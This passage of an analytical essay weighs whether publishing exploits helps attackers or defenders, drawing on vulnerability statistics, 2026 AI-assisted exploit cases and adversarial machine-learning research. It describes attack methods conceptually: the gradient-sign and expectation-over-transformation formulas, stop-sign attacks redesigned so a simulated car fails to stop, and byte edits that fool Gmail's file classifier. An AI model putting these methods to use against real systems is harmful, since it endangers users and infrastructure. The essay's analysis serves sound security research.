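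That top figure calls for caution because Bilge and Dumitras counted downloads of the files before disclosure and detections by antivirus software after it. They also divided the periods at the disclosure of the flaw, not the release of an exploit. They had a date for public exploit code in only four of the 18 cases, and in all four the code came out within a day of the disclosure. Such data can't separate the effect of the code from the effect of the announcement.

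The study is better evidence about who gains. For 15 of the 18 flaws, attacks before disclosure had reached fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million computers. A few capable attackers already had a working exploit (Shevlane and Dafoe's counterfactual possession), so they had nothing to learn from its publication. Attacks increased after disclosure, probably in large part because of people who had not had the exploit before.

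*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (Mitra and Ransbotham, 2015) offers a more direct comparison, between attacks on fully disclosed flaws and attacks on flaws with limited disclosure. Full disclosure raised the risk of a first attack and made attacks spread faster and reach more of the potential targets, but it did not change the total volume of attacks. The researchers' 2016 summary, *Should people who discover a software vulnerability make the information public?*, adds that attack activity also ends sooner after full disclosure.

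On this evidence, publishing exploit code mostly makes attacks happen earlier and leaves their total number unchanged. The earlier timing is still harmful, because more machines are unpatched in the first week than three months later. Limited disclosure can withhold technical details as well as code, so some of the effect may come from publishing those details.

Mitra and Ransbotham also found that full disclosure had a larger effect in periods when researchers were reporting many flaws at once. They suggest that attackers may choose times when security staff are overloaded. If so, 2026 is a bad time to publish exploits for ordinary software, because AI is discovering so many flaws.

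### Flaws with and without public code

The largest effect sizes come from Kenna's data, which combine vulnerability scans from nearly 500 organisations with records of attempted attacks from several sources, chiefly the security company Fortinet. In the 2017–2020 set, 3.7 percent of CVEs had recorded exploitation in the wild, and 1.3 percent had both exploitation and public code. From these shares one can work out how much likelier exploitation was when code existed:

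- with public code, 1.3 ÷ 6.5 = 20 percent of flaws had recorded exploitation;
- without it, (3.7 − 1.3) ÷ (100 − 6.5) = about 2.6 percent did.

That is a ratio of nearly eight. Kenna Security reports that, among exploited flaws, those with public exploit code had almost 15 times as much attack activity as those without, across six times as many organisations.

Public exploit code and exploitation are only loosely connected. Four-fifths of the flaws with public code had no recorded exploitation, and about two-thirds of the exploited flaws had no public code, though attackers exploited those on a smaller scale.

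The timing of release also matters. Kenna Security's *Prioritization to Prediction Volume 6* tracked 473 CVEs from 2019 that attackers had exploited. Exploitation ran an average of 47 days earlier when exploit code came out before the patch than when the patch came first. Volume 7, which covered more flaws over a longer period, put the difference at 98 days. It warns against reading much into the exact number, because the exploitation curves for the two groups keep drifting apart and a longer study would give a bigger gap.

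Kenna Security also looked for benefits to defenders. When exploit code came out before the patch, organisations took slightly longer to fix the flaw, averaging 63 days in the first year against 53 when the patch came first. This counts against the argument that early code pushes organisations to act sooner. The signatures that security products use to recognise an attack also arrived later. Kenna Security concludes that releasing exploits before patches harms defenders, and suggests that releasing them at all may help attackers more than defenders.

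The second half of that conclusion goes beyond what the tests support. They compared exploit code released before a patch with exploit code released after one, so they provide little evidence about whether releasing code after a patch is worse for defenders than releasing none. Nor did anyone measure whether having an exploit helps a security team judge its own exposure, which is what Lohn and Hoffman care about.

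Forecasters have found public exploit code useful too. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) is a free service that estimates the probability that someone will try to exploit a given CVE in the next 30 days. (The first version, described in the 2019 paper *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)*, forecast a flaw's first twelve months.) *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023) describes the third version, built from 192,035 CVEs and 6.4 million observations of attempted exploitation. The paper splits each prediction into the amounts that its inputs contributed, and public exploit code contributed more on average than any other class of input.

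As a single input, though, code in the archive Exploit-DB ranked only fourth. The number of references in the CVE entry, a rough measure of how much attention a flaw has had, ranked first, followed by two phrases in the flaw's description, "remote attackers" and "code execution".

Attempts to exploit a vulnerability seem to depend a great deal on how finished the code is. Metasploit is a toolkit of exploits that users can run with little adjustment. In December 2022, attackers or testers tried to exploit 60.5 percent of the CVEs that had a Metasploit module, compared with roughly 4 percent of all CVEs. Outsiders cannot check how much weight the service gives to exploit code today, because its operator does not publish the underlying data or the model, as *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) points out.

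### Why the gap probably overstates the effect

A flaw that gives a stranger control of a popular server attracts both attackers and researchers, and the researchers may publish exploits for it. Attacks and public code will then go together even if no attacker ever reads the code. The flaw's appeal is a confounder, a shared cause of both. This isn't a problem for EPSS, since its forecasts work equally well whether the code causes the attacks or merely accompanies them, but anyone deciding whether to publish an exploit has to consider which is true.

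An invented example shows how large the distortion can be. Of 10,000 flaws, 1,000 are easy to exploit and 9,000 are hard. Attackers exploit half of the easy ones and 2 percent of the hard ones, whether or not exploit code is public. Researchers publish code for 600 of the easy flaws and 400 of the hard ones.

| | Flaws | Exploited | Share exploited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code published | 1,000 (600 easy, 400 hard) | 308 | 31% |
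| No code published | 9,000 (400 easy, 8,600 hard) | 372 | 4% |

Flaws with public exploit code appear more than seven times as likely to be attacked as those without it, which is close to the ratio in Kenna's data, but publication caused none of this difference.

Kenna's analysts knew about the problem. In Volume 6 they noticed that exploit code tends to appear around the day of the patch, and attributed this to a "collective realization that a vulnerability is important". They were less cautious about the link between exploit code and attacks, where they thought inferring causation from correlation "may not be a leap too far".

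Severity, popularity and broad type of flaw don't seem to fully explain the gap in attack activity between flaws with public exploit code and those without. In Kenna's studies, the exploitation curves hardly change with the official severity score, and in the earlier volume a product's popularity was only weakly related to how many attacks it drew. When Kenna restricted the comparison to flaws that let an attacker run code remotely, the gap grew from 15-fold to nearly 30-fold. Ease of exploitation is harder to rule out, because when a flaw is easy to exploit, both the people who publish exploits and attackers can write them quickly. To account for this, a researcher would have to match each flaw that had public code with an equally easy one that didn't, which Kenna's studies don't do.

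The sensors behind these records also introduce bias. Most recognise an attack by its signature, so they miss any attack for which nobody has written one, and a signature is easier to write with an exploit to copy. Kenna tried to test for this bias by checking whether detections jumped as soon as a signature arrived, as they should have if sensors had been missing attacks already under way. Less than 0.2 percent of all detections fell on the first day. This is decent evidence about timing, but it doesn't cover attacks on flaws that never got a signature.

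The sensors also count failed attempts, including those against targets that don't run the vulnerable software. The counts don't separate criminals' attacks from security teams' tests that use the same public code. Based on experience, Jacobs and colleagues don't think such tests make up a significant share, but they have no way to measure it. Kenna sold a product whose value depended on customers caring which flaws attackers were using.

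Publication probably still helps attackers. People who write malware and hacking tools can copy public code, and two research groups with different data both found that attacks come earlier and reach more victims after publication. The 15-fold figure is more likely too high than too low. Mitra and Ransbotham found no change in the total volume of attacks, which suggests that a good part of the apparent increase may be attacks that would otherwise have come later.

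### Exploits from patches and rumours in 2026

All of these records come from a time when turning a description or a patch into an exploit took skill and usually days of work. Anyone with a patch can compare the old code with the new and work back from the changed lines to the mistake. Withholding the exploit gave defenders the time that attackers needed to write their own.

Himanshu Anand, whose criticism of the 90-day embargo came up earlier, used a language model to build a working exploit from the changes in some React security patches. The Decoder reports that this took him 30 minutes, where an experienced engineer used to need days. Anand has worked in security for more than a decade, so his result shows how much a model can speed up an expert, but not that a beginner could do the same.

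Defenders need far longer than half an hour. In the 2019 data, organisations took about a month after a patch to fix half of their affected machines and about five months to fix 80 percent. Withholding exploit code for a few days only ever protected them for a small part of that period, and it now gives them almost no protection against someone with Anand's skill and tools.

Models also find flaws that nobody has announced. Anand reported a bug that let an online shop's customers check out for zero dollars, and learned that ten other people had already reported it in the previous six weeks. With so many people finding it, some dishonest people may have found it too.

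In the spring of 2026, attackers exploited two Linux flaws within days of their publication, one of them after an embargo had failed. In late April, a team called Xint Code published Copy Fail, a flaw it had found with a one-hour AI scan. A 732-byte script could give an attacker full control of nearly any Linux system dating back to 2017. Within days, Iranian attackers were using the flaw to take over servers and flood other sites with traffic. A week after Copy Fail, the researcher Hyunwoo Kim had a five-day embargo in place with the groups that distribute Linux for a flaw called Dirty Frag. The embargo ended within hours because other people had independently found and published the same class of flaw. No distributor had a patch ready, and Microsoft confirmed attacks within 24 hours.

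Copy Fail looks like a familiar case of misuse following publication. Dirty Frag is more troubling for the embargo system because, according to The Decoder, nobody who had agreed to the embargo broke it. An embargo only works if other people are slow to discover the vulnerability, and in this case they discovered it quickly.

An even vaguer hint may be enough for an AI agent to find an exploit. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes an open-source developer whose agents found one before the public patch existed, with only a rough idea of the flaw to go on. The programmer Simon Willison commented that such fast discovery seems incompatible with the way open-source projects run embargoes. This is one developer's experience with one flaw, and it doesn't show how often agents fail when given an equally vague hint. But limited disclosure always gives a hint, so an announcement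 that names the component and the kind of flaw but omits the exploit may already give an agent what it needs.

Criminals have begun to build exploits with AI. Help Net Security's *Google researchers uncover criminal zero-day exploit likely built with AI* describes an exploit for a popular open-source administration tool that let attackers who already had a user's password bypass two-factor authentication. Google's researchers inferred the use of AI from the script's textbook-style explanatory notes and invented severity score. They worked with the vendor to disclose the flaw before the criminals could launch their planned mass attack. The criminals did not work from a public exploit or patch, so withholding code would not have protected anyone.

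### Exploitarium

On 27 June 2026, someone using the name "bikini" published about 15 proof-of-concept exploits on GitHub under the title Exploitarium, and the number grew past 30 over the following days. The exploits affected the Linux kernel, the media player VLC, the compression program 7-Zip and many other open-source projects. Bikini told Infosecurity Magazine that none of the maintainers had received a warning. An OpenAI model had helped find the bugs, and bikini had checked them and typed the exploits by hand.

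Twelve of the issues soon received new CVE identifiers. The most serious flaw in the collection, CVE-2026-55200 in the libssh2 library, has a severity score of 9.2 and lets an attacker run code without logging in. When the magazine published its report, the library's developers had written a fix but had not finished the formal release containing it.

There is little evidence of later exploitation. Ethan Andrews, an analyst at Federal Signal Corporation, told the magazine that attackers were actively exploiting the libssh2 flaw, but no published data supports his statement. Even if he is right, Exploitarium may not have led to the attacks, because another researcher, Tristan Madani, had reported the same flaw to VulnCheck, which disclosed it through formal channels. The magazine reports no attacks using the other exploits, and Andrews said that people in the field had dismissed some of the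 issues as low-impact noise.

Bikini argued that open release "just speeds up the patching process" and so limits attackers who already know about a flaw. Kenna found that organisations fixed such flaws about ten days later, but this only partly counts against Bikini's argument because it measures how fast users applied fixes, not how fast developers wrote them. Defenders did benefit from the release, as Andrews wrote 44 detection rules as new exploits appeared and gave them away. He might have written them just as well from a private copy a few weeks before the code became public.

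### A vendor's price for an exploit

If models can routinely build exploits from patches, the price matters as much as the speed. The only price reported here comes from Anyday Security, which has a commercial interest in the subject. In *"No Public PoC" Is Dead* (2026), dated 11 November, the company says it gave GLM-5.3, a model whose weights anyone can download, the public advisory and the patch for hundreds of flaws in Chrome, Firefox, Windows and the Linux kernel. It claims to have got at least a reproducible crash from more than 200 of them, at a median cost of $25.42. It says no public exploit existed for 80 percent of the working exploits.

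This is an unverified vendor claim, and the announcement leaves out the numbers a reader would need to judge it. Turning a crash into an exploit that takes control of a machine often requires much more work, and the company doesn't say how many of the 200 got that far. It describes one Linux flaw that did, at a cost of $48.65. It gives the number of attempts only as "hundreds", so the success rate is unknown, and it is unclear whether the median includes the failures. The post ends by offering the exploits to verified defenders, so the company profits if readers believe that attackers already have them. The general direction of the claim is consistent with Anand's experience and the rumour case, but the price isn't reliable evidence until someone independent repeats the test.

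### What this does to the comparison

Withholding conventional exploit code protected people in 2022 because many attackers could not write it themselves. In the previous section's invented example, adding finished code to a written description raised the number of attackers from 40 to 60. Suppose half of the 20 who needed the code can now get it from a language model. Withholding it then leaves 50 attackers, so publishing it increases their number by 20 percent instead of 50 percent. Defenders break even if the exploit helps them cut the attackers' success rate by about 17 percent, rather than by a third. If all 20 can get the code from a model, publishing it adds no attackers.

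The benefit of publishing also shrinks, because a security team can ask a model for the exploit just as an attacker can, but it probably shrinks by less. An attacker can use one good exploit on thousands of targets, while a company with 1,000 unpatched flaws would have to build 1,000 exploits to test them all. Even at Anyday's price, the company would spend about $25,000 and the attacker $25. Published code lets defenders share that expense.

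Publishing a conventional exploit after the patch now gives attackers less than it did when Lohn and Hoffman compared conventional and machine-learning exploits. This weakens the case for treating machine learning differently, even if its exploits are as unreliable as they said. In some cases, publishing a machine-learning exploit could even help attackers more than publishing a conventional one. A model that rebuilds a conventional exploit usually has a patch to work from, but many machine-learning vulnerabilities will never have one. Attackers then have no changed lines to study, so withholding exploit code may still delay them significantly, unless automated tools turn out to be equally good at attacking machine-learning defences.

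## Laboratory experiments: how reliable machine-learning exploits are

Lohn and Hoffman's misuse premise is that machine-learning exploits are too brittle to be much use to attackers. Laboratory experiments support this when someone reuses an exploit, unchanged, on a different model and under different conditions from those it was built for. They support it much less when the attacker can predict how conditions will vary and design the exploit for that.

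### Why a small change can undo an evasion attack

A white-box attacker can calculate, for every pixel in an image, whether making it slightly lighter or darker would push the model towards a mistake. The fast gradient sign method, one of the simplest attacks, changes every pixel by the same small amount ε in the harmful direction:

x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ)

Here *x* is the original image, *J* measures the model's error, and the gradient ∇ₓJ gives the effect of each pixel on that error. The attack works because thousands of tiny pixel changes, each with little effect on its own, all increase the error.

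An invented example shows why this is fragile. Suppose a classifier adds up 10,000 pixel values, each weighted by +0.01 or −0.01. Changing every pixel by one unit in the direction that helps the attacker moves the total by 10,000 × 0.01 = 100. If the camera then moves slightly, each change lands on the neighbouring pixel. If neighbouring weights are unrelated, about half of the changes now move the total in the opposite direction, and it typically moves by only √10,000 × 0.01 = 1. The attack loses 99 percent of its effect, although a person would see almost the same picture.

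Switching to another model has a similar but often weaker effect. If the second model's weights have the same sign as the first's on 55 percent of pixels, the attack moves its total by (0.55 − 0.45) × 100 = 10. Real networks are more complicated, but roughly speaking, attacks transfer because models that have learned similar things share some weaknesses.

In *Robust adversarial inputs*, a post for OpenAI, Athalye (2017) reported that a classifier labelled an altered picture of a cat as a desktop computer. Enlarging the picture by 0.2 percent was enough to make the classifier label it as a cat again.

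### The stop-sign dispute of 2017

Athalye was replying to *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (Lu, Sibai and colleagues, 2017), which argued that a self-driving car sees a stop sign from many distances and angles, so an altered sign would fool it only briefly. The researchers printed ordinary and altered signs on A4 paper and photographed them from two distances. At 0.5 metres, their most effective attack cut the share of signs that a detector found from 65 to 29 percent, but at 1.5 metres it cut the share only from 28 to 27 percent. If nobody could build adversarial examples that worked under most viewing conditions, they wrote, the subject might become "a curiosity with little practical impact".

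This was weak evidence for such a broad claim. Most of it came from two distances, and at the longer one the detector also missed most of the ordinary signs. One attack, built against a classifier, worked better from further away. Lu and colleagues took this to mean that each attack has a distance at which it works best.

OpenAI's researchers needed only five days to answer, according to Quartz's *Instead of hacking self-driving cars, researchers are trying to hack the world*. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, set out the full method, which they called expectation over transformation. An ordinary attack looks for an image *x′* that the model mislabels as it stands. Theirs looks for the image that maximises

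E_{t∼T} [ log P(wrong label | t(x′)) ]

where *t* is a random change of angle, distance, lighting or camera noise drawn from a chosen set *T*. In effect, the attacker keeps only the alterations that still help, on average, when the view changes. This has a price, since covering a wider range of views generally takes larger and more visible alterations.

Athalye and colleagues made 1,000 altered images this way and tested each under 1,000 random changes. On average, the classifier gave the attacker's chosen label 96.4 percent of the time. They also 3D-printed a turtle and a baseball with altered surfaces and took 100 photographs of each from many viewpoints. The classifier labeled the turtle a rifle in 82 photographs and the baseball an espresso in 59.

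These results showed that an attack can survive a change of view, but they came from a classifier that the attackers could fully inspect. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), Ivan Evtimov and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign. A road-sign classifier misread it in every laboratory image and in 84.8 percent of frames filmed from a moving vehicle. A car, however, needs a detector, which has to find the sign in a wide scene before labelling it. In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017), Lu, Sibai and colleagues ran two standard detectors on images and videos of Evtimov's signs, and both detected them about as well as real signs. They attributed the difference to Evtimov's team cropping each frame closely around the sign and resizing it, which removed most of the variation in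 distance and angle. Lu and colleagues said that nobody had yet shown a physical object that fooled a detector, but they did not claim that detectors were immune.

### Later tests of signs and patches

Researchers have since fooled detectors with printed patterns many times, but success still depends heavily on distance and angle. Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *AdvScene*, reconstructed real places in three dimensions from photographs, attached an adversarial patch (a printed pattern designed to fool a model) to an object in each, and viewed it from new positions. A patch that worked from the view it was designed for often failed outside a narrow range of angles and distances. Designing the patch for realistic changes of viewpoint widened that range, as expected from Athalye's method.

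Researchers usually test patches by pasting a flat picture of the patch into an image and distorting it. Yuan and Zhang also found that for close views from the side, this method could predict a high success rate when the printed patch almost never worked. Published success rates that rely on it may therefore be too high.

Other recent tests showed similar limits. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) reports close to 80 percent success for traffic-sign patches when the attacker has white-box access, but the rate falls as the camera moves away. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025), a detector's precision score recovered from 60 to 85 percent as the distance grew from 0 to 9 metres. By contrast, *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) claims consistently high success in real scenes. Such claims need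 careful checking because, as *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) describes, physical tests often present isolated successes that hide how limited a patch is.

### From missed frames to a missed stop

An attack that fools a detector in many frames may still not make a car run a stop sign. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, printed full-size altered signs and filmed them from 45 metres down to 4. They measured how often each detector missed the sign at each distance, then fed those rates into a simulated car with tracking, planning and braking software. They tried five combinations of attack and detector at 25, 30 and 35 miles per hour, with ten runs at each speed. The car never ran the stop sign, although the best attack had a 71.2 percent success rate against the detector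 alone.

The 71.2 percent figure is misleading because it is an average over nine distance bands, and in the five furthest ones the detector never found an ordinary stop sign either. Between 10 and 20 metres, it found the altered sign slightly more often than the ordinary one. The attack made a real difference only in the last 10 metres, which is less than the roughly 15 metres a car travelling at 30 miles per hour needs to stop.

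Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks for the whole car. They concentrated on the critical range, which runs from where the detector starts to see a sign to where braking becomes too late. They also optimised each pattern for the mix of sign sizes that an approaching camera would see. The results changed completely:

| Attack and detector | Frames missed in critical range, original | Frames missed in critical range, redesigned | Runs in which the car ran the sign, original | Runs in which the car ran the sign, redesigned |
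|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 on YOLO v2 | 33.1% | 84.6% | 0% | 100% at 25 mph |
| FTE on YOLO v3 | 33.8% | 65.6% | 0% | 40% at 25 mph, 100% at 30 mph |
| FTE on YOLO v5 | 26.6% | 57.4% | 0% | 0% at 25 mph, 80% at 30 mph, 100% at 35 mph |

RP2 is the sticker method from 2017, FTE is a later attack, and the YOLO models are detectors. With different tracking and braking settings, one of the original attacks also made the car fail to stop at the sign in 18 percent of runs on average. An existing T-shirt pattern that hides pedestrians caused collisions in about 47 percent of simulated runs, and a redesigned version caused them in about 82 percent.

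The misuse premise was therefore true of the stop-sign attacks as first published, at the usual settings, until someone worked out why the attacks failed. Shevlane and Dafoe's advice to judge a line of research rather than a single result applies here, because publishing the redesign method gives an attacker much more than publishing any one sign.

The experiment also shows that experts can use some attacks without published code. None of the stop-sign attacks came with source code, and their inventors could not supply it when asked. Wang and colleagues rebuilt two of the attacks themselves, and their version of RP2 succeeded 61.0 percent of the time, compared with 63.5 percent for the original in the same setting. For the third attack they had only the finished images, which were a poor substitute for the method that produced them. The images worked poorly against their copy of one detector,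 perhaps because the copy differed from the one the attack's inventors had used.

### When brittleness protects the target

An unreliable exploit is little use to an attacker who must succeed in every frame, but it can be enough for one who needs to succeed only once, as the missile-launcher example showed. That example assumed that frames and tries are independent.

Neighbouring video frames are rarely independent, because they show almost the same scene. Repeated tries with slight variations on one input may also succeed or fail together. The table shows how this changes the attacker's chances in both cases:

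| | 95% per frame, all 100 frames needed | 2% per try, one success in 200 needed |
|---|---|---|
| Every frame or try is independent | 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.6% | 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰ ≈ 98% |
| Groups of ten succeed or fail together | 60% | 33% |
| All succeed or fail together | 95% | 2% |

Correlation between the outcomes of repeated attempts helps an attacker who must keep succeeding, but hurts one who needs only a single success. The latter can reduce the correlation by trying very different inputs or moving to other targets.

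Many systems fall between these extremes. A car's tracking software typically forgets a sign only after the detector has missed it several times in a row, and one setting that Wang and colleagues tested requires six misses. Between 15 and 20 metres, the original FTE attack made YOLO v3 miss the sign in 12.7 percent of frames, and the redesigned attack in 94.0 percent. If frames are independent, the chance that any particular run of six frames are all misses is:

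- original attack: 0.127⁶, or about 4 in a million;
- redesigned attack: 0.94⁶, or about 69 percent.

The miss rate rose about sevenfold, but the chance of six misses in a row rose more than 100,000-fold. An improvement that looks modest in a paper can therefore make a useless exploit dangerous. Defenders can use the same arithmetic. A tracker that requires 40 misses in a row, another tested setting, would cut the redesigned attack's chance for a given run from 69 to about 8 percent, but it would also remember signs the car has already passed.

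The simulation treated the car's missed detections in different frames as independent. Real misses tend to cluster, which makes long runs of misses more likely when the miss rate is low. The original attacks might therefore have done somewhat better on a real road than in the simulation.

Limits on attempts protect against attackers who need only one success. If a system locks an account after five tries, the 2 percent attack succeeds only about 10 percent of the time. But an attacker with 40 accounts has 200 tries again, so the limit works only if new accounts are hard to get. Detection can work better. Suppose each failed try has a 5 percent chance of getting the attacker caught, which ends the attack. The chance of succeeding before being caught is then

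0.02 ÷ (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.05) ≈ 29 percent,

however many tries the attacker is willing to make.

### Attacking a model the attacker has not seen

Attackers who rely on transfer have to choose a substitute model on which to build the attack. Alecci, Conti and colleagues (2023), in *Your Attack Is Too DUMB*, became interested in this problem when they tried to attack large companies' commercial models and realised they did not know what data to train a substitute on, which architecture (overall design) to use, or how the companies had balanced their training examples. In many earlier experiments, researchers had implicitly assumed that attacker and victim made the same choices.

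They tested these assumptions one at a time and together. They collected images from Bing and Google for three tasks: telling bikes from motorbikes, cats from dogs, and men from women. For each task and source, they trained three architectures at four class balances, from an even split to 20/80, for a total of 72 models. They then ran 13 attacks across the possible pairings of substitute and victim, for a total of 12,960 tests.

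Whether the architectures matched had the largest effect. The best attack, which was designed for transfer, succeeded almost every time in four of the eight combinations of conditions on the men-and-women task. Alecci and colleagues describe the attacks as "almost unsuccessful" when the architectures differed. The source of the images had a smaller and less consistent effect. Class balance also mattered, because it was much easier to make a model misjudge members of the class it had seen less of. Many security filters are trained on data in which malicious examples are rare, so this imbalance could help attackers evade them.

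These findings support Lohn and Hoffman on transfer between different architectures, but they fit poorly with the claim that customised models have customised weaknesses. The experiment used standard models of the kind that developers fine-tune, or adapt with further training. Attacks transferred fairly well between two models with the same architecture but different training images, which roughly resemble two customers' versions of one base model. If commercial models behave the same way, an attacker or a tester may need to know little more than the name of a company's base model.

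Some attackers may not need a substitute model. Alecci and colleagues compared the seven calculated attacks with six simple edits, such as blurring the picture or covering part of it with a black square. The simple edits did better in 79, 81 and 101 of the 336 comparisons for each of the three tasks, or about a quarter overall, mostly where the architectures differed. In those cases, publishing sophisticated attack code would give an attacker little advantage over using an ordinary photo editor.

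The tests have limits. Each task had only two possible answers, and the models were already old in 2023. The attacks could also distort the images quite heavily, and subtler changes would probably have transferred less well.

### Network intrusion detectors

An intrusion detector looks for signs of an attack in a network's traffic. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (elShehaby and Matrawy, 2026) explains why such a detector is much harder to attack than an image classifier. Outsiders normally cannot see the detector's verdicts, so they cannot learn from repeated attempts. They also cannot directly change the numbers the model receives, such as the size of the largest packet. They have to change the traffic so that processing it produces the numbers they want, and the traffic must still carry out the attack.

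The model may also change before the attacker uses the exploit. Experiments indicate that regularly retraining a detector on recent data can make attacks less effective, even if the new data contain no adversarial examples.

In a second paper, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, elShehaby and Matrawy (2026) removed all of these obstacles by giving the attacker full white-box access and letting it change the model's input numbers directly. They ran about 2,200 experiments, varying the number of layers in the network from one to five and the number of traffic features from 12 to 123. Attacks succeeded more often against deeper networks and as the number of features grew beyond 30. The result for features fits the pixel example above, where many small changes add up. A shallow network with few features resisted attack better than deeper ones that had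 trained on adversarial examples.

The researchers call their assumptions "intentionally generous to the attacker". The experiments therefore show which designs are weak but don't measure how often a real intruder would get through. But the detector's owner fits these assumptions quite well, so a published exploit plausibly helps testers more than attackers here. This advantage shrinks if the detector is a standard product, because an attacker can then buy a copy and study it in private.

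### Can language models write the attack themselves?

Publishing attack code saves attackers less work if an AI agent can write it for them. An agent can try to break the many public machine-learning defences even without a patch to work back from. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measured how often agents succeed.

The experiment used 75 defences against adversarial images, of which 51 were real research code and 24 were tidy versions from a self-study course. Each agent received a defence's code and 1,000 images, and had to alter the images within a fixed limit. A defence counted as broken if the model's accuracy fell below half its normal level.

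Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, broke 18 of the 24 teaching examples but 6 of the 51 real defences (9 according to one figure caption). Its successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, broke fewer teaching examples (13) but more real defences (11). Tests on tidy teaching code alone would have overstated what both models could do with real code.

The researchers had their agents work in four steps, which shows where Claude 3.7 Sonnet got stuck on the 51 real defences:

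1. It got the defended model running in a usable form in 31 cases.
2. It made the model differentiable, so that it could calculate the effect of each pixel, in 22.
3. It made a simple one-step attack work in 13.
4. It turned this into a full attack, which repeats the step many times, in 11.

Most failures came from the code rather than the theory of the attack. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written with an early version of the programming library TensorFlow, mainly because the agents kept calling functions that did not exist in that version. Giving an agent a paper that described how to break the defence did not help significantly. Finished attack code would have spared the agents most of the steps at which they failed, so publishing it would have helped these models far more than publishing a description.

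Security teams would also have benefited from it, because their agents would have failed at the same steps. Where the agents succeeded, the work was cheap. The average cost per defence ranged from $0.51 to $3.74, depending on the model.

These figures describe models from 2024 and early 2025, and they probably understate what current agents can do. Carlini and colleagues noted that agents had gone from 4 to 55 percent on a standard programming test in under a year. Such tests require skills like dealing with old libraries and messy code. If today's agents can break most of the 51 real defences unaided, withholding attack code for defences like these now delays attackers only briefly. It would still delay attacks on systems whose code and parameters are private, because every agent in the benchmark had direct access to the defence.

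## Tests on deployed products: do laboratory exploits still work

Companies usually keep a commercial product's code and parameters private, so outsiders mostly have to develop exploits on other models and rely on them transferring to the product. Testing the product itself shows whether they do. It also includes the rules, checks and other models around the target model, which most laboratory experiments leave out.

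### Malware in Gmail

Thorough malware scanning takes a lot of time and computing power, so Gmail does not run every scanner on every attachment. It first checks quickly for known malware. A machine-learning model called Magika then helps identify the file's type, and Gmail sends the file to a scanner that specialises in that type. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System to Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) studied what happens when someone fools Magika. If Magika misclassifies a malicious PDF as another type of file, Gmail sends it to the wrong scanner, which may let it through.

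The researchers all worked at Google or its DeepMind laboratory at the time, but they did not need inside access for the attack. Google had released Magika for anyone to download, and Gmail ran the same version with the same parameters, so anyone could make a white-box attack on part of a commercial email service. Magika's developers had never claimed that it would resist attack, and had said they looked forward to seeing adversarial examples.

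Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of a file, whatever the file's size. Nasr and colleagues tested 1,130 files, ten for each of the 113 types that Magika recognised. When they could change any byte, five changes were enough to make Magika misidentify 90 percent of the files. Many such changes would stop a file from opening, so they repeated the attack on seven common formats, including PDFs and Office documents, changing only bytes that do not affect how the file works. The attack could still make Magika misidentify every file, and 13 changed bytes were enough in 90 percent of cases.

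Those percentages describe Magika alone, and the paper reports only one demonstration against Gmail as a whole. The researchers altered a malicious PDF that popular antivirus programs already missed and sent it to a second account of their own, where it arrived. Gmail also checks file extensions, and a file labelled as a PDF seemed to go to the PDF scanner regardless of how Magika classified it, so the attachment had to be sent without its usual extension. It still opened normally on one version of Linux, but on other systems the attacker might have to persuade the victim to rename it. The demonstration shows that malware could get through this way, but it doesn't provide a success rate for Gmail as a whole.

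Nasr and colleagues then measured how much Google would gain by keeping Gmail's version of the model private. They trained a substitute on similar data from a different random starting point. Attacks built on this single substitute fooled the target 35 percent of the time with ten bytes changed, compared with about 90 percent for a white-box attack. An attacker can recover most of the difference by training more substitutes and looking for changes that fool all of them. Secretly varying which parts of the file the model reads also failed against an attacker with enough substitutes. Training the model on adversarial examples lowered its accuracy on ordinary files from 99 to 97 percent when the training covered ten-byte attacks, and to below 90 percent when it covered 15-byte attacks.

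The most effective defence scrambles a file's bytes with a secret key before the model reads them, using one round of a standard encryption method. More rounds would hide too much from the model. An attacker who had trained 512 substitute models, each with a different key, still had to change 50 bytes to succeed 20 percent of the time. The scrambling takes less than a microsecond per file, and Google added it to Gmail before the paper came out.

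This mitigates the vulnerability without removing it. Someone with the key, or with the resources for extensive trial and error against Gmail, could still attack the model. The researchers acknowledge that the number of changed bytes is a poor measure of difficulty. Nobody inspects the bytes by eye, and malware with 1,000 altered bytes does as much damage as malware with ten. The result shows that the new version is much harder to attack than the old one, but a determined attacker could change more than 50 bytes.

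Gmail's team approved the test in advance and its publication afterwards. Nasr and colleagues released the code for the defence but withheld the attack code because they feared criminals would use it in malware campaigns. They invited universities to ask for access to it. The paper still describes the attack, which adapts a method other researchers had already published.

The researchers say the public model no longer gives attackers any advantage against Gmail. Any other organisation that still uses the public model without the new defence is presumably as exposed as Gmail was. Its security team, the kind of tester Lohn and Hoffman want to help, would learn from the attack code how easily its own system fails. But attackers can download the same parameters, so these testers lack the advantage in access that would make publication safer.

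### Traffic signs and real cars

The stop-sign attacks described in the previous section were tested on research models and a simulated car. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed consistent success against a commercial car's sign recognition, but a result from one system could not show whether other cars had the same weakness. Ningfei Wang, the lead researcher of the simulation, later tested similar signs on real cars from several brands. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested recent car models from four of five brands (Tesla, Toyota, Nissan, Mazda and Hyundai), and agreed with the manufacturers not to reveal which four.

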